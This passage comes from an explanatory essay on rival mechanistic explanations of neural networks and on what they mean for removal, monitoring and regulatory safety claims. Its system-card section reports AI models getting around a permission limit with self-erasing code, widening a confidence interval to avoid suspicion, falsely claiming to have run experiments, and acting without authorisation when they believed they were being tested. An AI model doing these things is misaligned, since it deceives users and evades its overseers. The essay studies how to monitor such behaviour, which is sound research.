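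The cause is a weaker signal in the same neurons. Most of them respond mainly to one circle and slightly to another with twice the frequency, which contributes a term proportional to

−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c).

This term helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, because the pizza score almost vanishes there. With a weight of one half, for example, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas in the pizza formula it ranges from 0 to 1. This brings it much closer to the clock formula, where the factor is constant.

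Zhong and colleagues had already noticed these extra circles, which they call accompanying pizzas, and derived the same formula for them. They concluded that the extra circles contribute little to the final predictions, since the network was 99.7% accurate without them. Both findings can be right, because a term can change the scores considerably without changing which answer scores highest. For the same reason, a network can have low distance irrelevance and still fit the clock formula well. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it reflects how the scores of right answers vary but not how large that variation is.

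### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search of a graph, which is the same procedure whether the programmer stores the nodes to visit in a queue or a linked list.

Their algorithm generalises the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset. The method works because 91 is 7 × 13, and it can't work for a prime number such as 59.

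Networks can do something similar with approximate cosets. On one of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, k is 17, which puts numbers that differ by 7 next to each other. A neuron whose response peaks at 0 also responds strongly to 7, 14, 52 and 45, and less strongly to numbers further around the circle. This narrows the answer down to one group of numbers. Neurons on another circle narrow it down to a different group, and together a few circles leave one clear answer.

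McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four circles are enough. This agrees well with Yip and colleagues' networks, most of which had three to five circles. But the theorem uses the clock formula for the scores, so it doesn't cover the weak spots of a pure pizza network.

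In networks with up to four layers and no attention, McCracken and colleagues could usually replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. This also worked in both clock and pizza transformers, although their later layers needed additional terms. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that use them. One-layer networks without trainable input embeddings are an exception to the rule about few circles, since they learn every possible frequency, about n/2 of them.

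McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They cite Stander and colleagues' work as evidence for this in permutation networks and as a refutation of the matrix account. Wu and colleagues' results weaken that support, because neurons in permutation networks follow the matrices as well as cosets, and the coset description alone wasn't enough to guarantee any accuracy. McCracken and colleagues haven't tested the groups between these two extremes.

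*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes another way to unify the algorithms. If each of two numbers is a point on a circle, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition maps this torus onto a single circle. The paper hypothesises that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all compute this map and differ only in the intermediate shapes of their representations.

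Whether clock and pizza are the same thus depends on what we compare.

| Level of description | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The function, a + b modulo 59 | Same |
| Combining approximate cosets from several circles | Same |
| The steps on each circle | Different: multiplying coordinates, or averaging points and taking absolute values |
| Scores from the absolute-value part of a uniform-attention network | Pizza |
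| Scores from the whole of that network | Closer to clock |

These verdicts don't contradict each other, but the abstract ones leave out information. Any account that covers both algorithms must omit everything that distinguishes them, including which inputs are hard. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that when only one of a network's circles is kept, the pizza network's accuracy drops to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference. An engineer compressing a network this way couldn't use the approximate-coset account to predict the drop.

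Moving to a more abstract level in this way can't settle the permutation dispute, because "the hidden layer multiplies matrices" and "the hidden layer checks cosets" are claims at the same level about the same neurons. Wu and colleagues made progress by going into more detail, down to the numbers that the neurons share, but this was not enough for nearly half of their networks.

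## Which disagreements matter for safety claims

Misunderstanding how a small network adds modulo 59 harms nobody. With more capable models, however, developers and regulators may use an explanation to support a specific safety claim, for example that switching off one part of the model will stop a dangerous behaviour. Two explanations can disagree on many points that are irrelevant to such a claim. The table sorts safety claims by what would make them false.

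| Claim | What would make it false | What to measure | Harmless disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: "disabling this part stops the behaviour" | Another part does the job instead | Ablation in the full model, including joint ablation of the parts that rival explanations name | Which step of a single path to disable |
| Monitoring: "this signal shows when it happens" | The behaviour occurs without the signal | Missed cases and false alarms, including on unfamiliar inputs | Where the cause lies, as long as the signal and the behaviour stay linked |
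| Generalisation: "it will behave this way in new conditions" | A new condition changes the behaviour | Forecasts, scored where the explanations differ | Anything that leaves the forecasts the same |
| Completeness: "nothing else produces it" | A second mechanism | What the model still does without the parts in the explanation | Extra parts that contribute nothing |
| Documentation: "the system works like this" | The statement is inaccurate, or equally competent analysts would contradict it | Accuracy of the statement, and agreement between analysts | Details that the statement leaves out |

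Overlap and edit distance are missing from the third column because they compare explanations with each other, while most of these claims are about the model. They still work as a quick warning. If two accurate circuits have little in common, that is a reason to try a joint ablation that includes the parts found only in the second circuit. High overlap is less useful because both circuits may leave out the same parts.

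Neither faithfulness nor a high IIA supports a removal claim. Faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas a removal claim requires that the model can't produce the behaviour without that circuit. Llama could still add after losing the dimensions that had a high IIA for the carry variable.

### The two-path example as a safety problem

Suppose an output of 1 from the two-path network is a harmful action, and x is 1 when the input contains the request that triggers that action. One developer believes explanation A, in which the action depends on P, and another believes explanation B, in which it depends on Q.

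| Claim | Developer who believes A | Developer who believes B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Zeroes P | Zeroes Q | The network acts as often as before in both cases |
| Monitoring on ordinary inputs | Reads P | Reads Q | No missed actions or false alarms in either case |
| Generalisation to inputs that leave Q stuck at 1 | Expects action only when x is 1 | Expects action every time | Action every time |
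| Completeness | Expects only the path through P to work | Expects only the path through Q to work | Either path is enough |

The disagreement about location is harmless for monitoring, because P and Q hold the same value on every ordinary input, but it matters for removal. If P were the only route, a circuit without P couldn't reproduce the behaviour, so B's success is a reason to doubt A's removal claim, and vice versa. Zeroing both nodes stops the action completely, but in a real model the combined set of parts may be large, and other abilities may depend on it.

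It would have been worse if the two developers had agreed. If their software had broken the tie in favour of P both times, their circuits would have been identical and the removal claim would still have been false, but nothing would have prompted the joint test.

Combining a removal claim with a monitoring claim can also go wrong. A developer who zeroes P and then checks the result with a monitor on P will see the alarms stop, although the network still acts whenever x is 1. The check has to use something the intervention didn't directly change, preferably the behaviour itself.

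The two monitors give different results on unusual inputs. If Q is stuck at 1, a monitor on P misses half of the actions, and if P is stuck at 1, a monitor on Q misses half. Having both rival explanations is better here than having one. An alarm that sounds when either node is 1 misses no actions, because the output is the larger of the two. A mismatch between P and Q is also informative, since it never occurs on the inputs used to test the monitors.

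The claim that an explanation is complete takes the most work to support, because it requires ruling out every other mechanism that could produce the behaviour. Finding a single backup mechanism refutes it. A developer who only needs to claim that removing a mechanism stops the behaviour can test the removal directly, though the result covers only the inputs they try.

### Rival explanations of the evidence in system cards

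Developers have begun to report evidence from a model's internals in system cards, the documents they publish about its testing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research digest, credits the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing audits based on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview led to a dispute with direct consequences for monitoring.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, examines the card's use of "emotion vectors", directions in the model's activations that correlate with human emotions. Researchers find these by having the model read stories about each emotion. A direction for desperation became more active while the model was failing at a task and less active once the model found a way through, even if by an illegitimate shortcut.

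Peiris describes two explanations that fit these results. The model may have internal states that function like emotions, in which case desperation drives it to cheat. Or it may represent its situation, such as having few options left or being watched, and the emotion vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language.

The choice matters for anyone who wants to use desperation as an early warning. If the model represents situations, the warning will work only in situations that resemble an emotional state. Peiris points to two episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. The card analyses both with other tools, including sparse autoencoder features, but gives no emotion readings. Peiris proposes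 taking them. If they are flat while the features for concealment are strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would miss this kind of behaviour.

Peiris also suggests checking whether features linked to cheating become active before the desperation vector does, and measuring how close the concealment features are to the emotion vectors. The card reports a cosine similarity of about 0.13 between a feature for unsafe code and its ten nearest emotion vectors. At that similarity, a single vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, although all 171 emotion vectors together could account for much more.

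Peiris favours the situational explanation, partly because amplifying desperation made the model cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. This is rather weak evidence, as an internal state could affect decisions without affecting tone. The situational explanation is also very flexible, because we can probably describe the situation after the fact to fit any pattern of activity. Even clear emotion readings during concealment wouldn't rule it out, since it allows emotions and situations to be correlated.

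So the proposed experiment tests the monitoring claim better than it tests the two explanations. Flat readings would show that the monitor fails in these episodes, whatever the model represents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses internal evidence to check its alignment assessment. An AI investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. It had access to a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short text, and looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what the model wrote. Another step grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed. The patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model internally represented as important, and taking an unauthorised action in a situation it represented as a test. Anthropic concluded that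 none indicated significant misalignment concerns.

In discussing these readings, the card describes no test of a rival interpretation. In one example, the model could not run code but told a user that one version of a game-playing program had won "in my runs". The tool translated the activations at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". According to the card, this suggests that the model knew it was making the result up. But the activations may have represented only the mismatch between the text and the facts, and the translation may have added the idea of invention. Researchers could alter the activations and see whether the model stops fabricating. They could also vary the prompt and search the training data, as researchers did in case studies of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same kind of tool.

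Whether this disagreement matters depends on the safety claim. The transcript alone shows that the user received a false report, whichever interpretation is right. The interpretations differ on whether the model knowingly deceived the user, which bears on what it might do in other situations. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. A monitor could use the signal behind this finding even if it falls short of awareness, provided it appears whenever the model breaks a rule.

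The September conclusion has two further gaps, however we interpret the readings. The investigator saw mostly transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so it couldn't find much that monitoring had missed. All the activations in the analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, so applying the result to the released version assumes that it generalises. The card's overall assessment doesn't rest on this analysis alone, and most of its evidence about alignment is behavioural.

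### Turning circuits into statements for a regulator

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Mahale asked what would happen if providers based part of this documentation on circuits. Mahale converted each of the 7,561 IOI circuits from the sweep of analysis settings into a structured statement, using a fixed program because a language model's own variability would have added to that of the circuits.

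The main version of the statement is for the person who oversees the system. It describes whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. This produced nine different statements.

| Statement | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
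| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four others | 9.0% |

Two circuits drawn at random give different statements 73.2% of the time. Mahale calls this the flip rate,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that produce statement c. With nine statements, the flip rate can't be much higher than 89%, which is what we would get if all nine were equally common.

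Much of the contrast between the two most common statements comes from circuit size. Mahale describes them as contradictory because they attribute the same behaviour to opposite ends of the network. But all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges produced the same statement, and the counts imply that it is the most common one, so these circuits account for two-thirds of its total. The second most common statement describes sparse circuits. A small circuit near the output could lie inside a large one that is mostly in the early layers, and both statements would then describe their circuits correctly.

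Mahale tested for this by removing size from the statement and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, but that figure averages two very different groups. Pairs of circuits with 5,000 edges or more, which make up about 40% of the same-size pairs, never disagree. Among the remaining pairs, the flip rate is about 45%.

Agreement between large circuits is weak evidence, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges also all produce the same statement. So 27.1% probably understates the problem for circuits small enough to be informative. But most of the remaining pairs are pairs of ten-edge circuits, which are too inaccurate for a competent analyst to put in an official document. The ten-edge circuits aren't the only cause, though, because circuits with 20 to 2,000 edges give a similar flip rate, about 46% with size classes included.

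The circuits do contain some information about location. At a fixed size, their full statements flip 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

### What the Act asks for

Mahale's quotations from the Act are accurate but omit context that affects their meaning. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". This phrase is part of a point about design specifications, which also requires the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise, so it seems to be mainly about what the provider set out to build. However, the design of a trained network reveals little about how it reaches a decision, so Mahale's reading remains possible.

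Another of the quoted passages, read in full, calls for an assessment of human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. Assessing such tools is different from describing the network's internal mechanism.

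Mahale also wrote a version of the statement for people affected by a decision. It begins with the part of the input that mattered most. This version is closer to the legal text, because the European Commission's *Article 86* gives those people a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". But the deployer gives them the explanation, and may have no access to the network's activations. Even the simplest form of this version, which has only two possible statements, flips 39.5% of the time.

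None of these provisions mentions circuits, and a provider could probably comply without one. Mahale's results therefore apply to providers who choose to support their documentation with circuits.

Mahale writes of providers "filing" this evidence, but the European Commission's *Article 11* requires them to draw up the documentation before the system goes on the market, in a form that lets authorities and notified bodies assess compliance. They must then keep it available to the authorities for ten years, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

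A more basic objection is that the main statement describes where a circuit is, while "general logic" suggests an algorithm. All 7,561 circuits could in principle carry out the same three steps in different places, and the statement would still flip. Mahale calls the mapping the study's choice most open to attack, and so fixed it in advance and published it. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between size classes were changed, and was 57.3% when size was left out without being held fixed. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on where the boundaries lie, but they don't test a statement about the algorithm.

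### An acceptance rule based on agreement

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if enough of the defensible analyses lead to it. The provider would:

1. list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each
2. publish the program that turns circuits into statements
3. run the analysis under all the settings and find π*, the share that produce the commonest statement
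4. submit the statement only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement
5. report the flip rate, how often each setting failed to produce a circuit, and how the results vary with circuit size

For tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, π* has to reach 95%, 90% and 80% respectively. It was 41.1% for the overseer's statement and 72.9% for the two-way statement for affected people, so neither met even the 20% tolerance.

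Standardising one setting wouldn't have been enough, because even the most effective choice, the evaluation metric, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Someone who looked only at the circuits would probably have standardised the ablation instead, because the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explained less than 1%. But fixing the ablation would have lowered the flip rate by only three points. This is a practical reason to measure disagreement in the statement itself.

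The rule spares regulators from deciding which settings are correct, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. In the two-path example, if every method breaks the tie in favour of P, then "the network uses only P" gets a π* of 100% and passes, although it is false. If half the methods return P and half return Q, "only P" and "only Q" each get 50%, and the true statement, that both paths work, gets 0%.

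Vague statements also pass easily. Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more would have a π* of 100% under Mahale's program, so a provider could satisfy the rule by choosing very large circuits. Requiring the statement to beat random circuits of the same size would prevent this, as would separately testing whether the statement is true of the model. Mahale made the comparison with random circuits in the study but didn't include it in the protocol.

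The provider also chooses which settings to list. Leaving out unfavourable ones would raise π*, and citing a source for each listed setting would not show which were left out. Even without manipulation, π* depends on the mix of settings. A more even balance of evaluation metrics among Mahale's circuits would have changed every share in the table.

All of these results come from one task in GPT-2 small, which isn't a high-risk system. Two explanations of a larger model would have more parts to disagree about, but Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall.

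### Auditing the explanations themselves

Lan and colleagues argue more broadly that hospitals, carmakers and banks can't rely on mechanistic explanations until there is a standard way to audit them. Their main example is the dispute over permutation networks.

One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial findings that don't justify a paper of their own. Discussion there would gradually produce guidelines for auditors. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

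Their fairly general sample guidelines include testing explanations on new inputs, reporting results for random examples instead of hand-picked ones, and running each method on a baseline where it should fail. That last check would have helped with the permutation networks, because the interventions that seemed to support the coset account also worked on networks that couldn't be using cosets.

An auditor assessing a safety claim could also ask for the most plausible rival explanation and an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Peiris's proposal takes this form and requires only existing tools and episodes the developer has already analysed.

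Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that their guidelines shouldn't serve as a definitive test of a study. They haven't yet recruited users for the platform or worked out who would enforce the guidelines. They also expect exhaustive testing of the largest models to be too expensive.

### Whether safety needs a unique explanation

Some researchers would say that rival explanations are not a problem if people can use each of them to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same result for every experiment.

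The comparison doesn't fit explanations A and B very well. They predict different results for an experiment that takes seconds to run, and running it would break the tie. The same may be true of some ties in real models.

The opposing view is that safety claims require knowing the true mechanism, because the most dangerous conditions may be untested. An explanation that relies on a correlation to predict well can fail when the situation changes or somebody edits the model, as happened with the attention heads that seemed to apply the nesting rule for brackets.

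Lan and colleagues respond to the pragmatic view differently. If an explanation is called good because it helps steer the model well, they ask what "well" means and whether the benchmark resembles the conditions of use. A pragmatist could accept both questions, since answering them requires better tests of prediction and control but doesn't require the explanation to be unique.

Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter standards for people who do want a unique explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. A more promising standard would require every explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and include a causal reason for excluding them. This would eliminate both A and B, since there is no such reason for either to exclude the other path. They also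 mention testing explanations against many criteria at once, but accept that uniqueness may be unachievable, partly because some of the searches are computationally intractable.

Many safety claims don't require settling which explanation is correct. A developer can check whether a claim holds under every explanation that has survived testing. Suppose A, B and the explanation with both paths are all still in contention. "Zeroing P stops the action" is true under A and false under the other two. "Zeroing P and Q together stops the action" is true under all three, so the developer can act on it now. For the same reason, the earlier calculation of how many interventions a claim requires ignores rival mechanisms under which the claim is still true.

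This approach fails if the true explanation isn't on the list. A third copy of x, in a node neither developer noticed, would keep the network acting after they zeroed both P and Q. They could discover this by running the joint ablation and checking the output, unless the third copy works only on inputs they didn't try.

Completeness claims are harder to protect in this way because a second mechanism would make them false. Several descriptions of one mechanism can all be compatible with such a claim, so before relying on it, a developer has to find out whether the rival explanations describe the same mechanism or different ones. In the two-path example, only the joint ablation distinguishes these cases.
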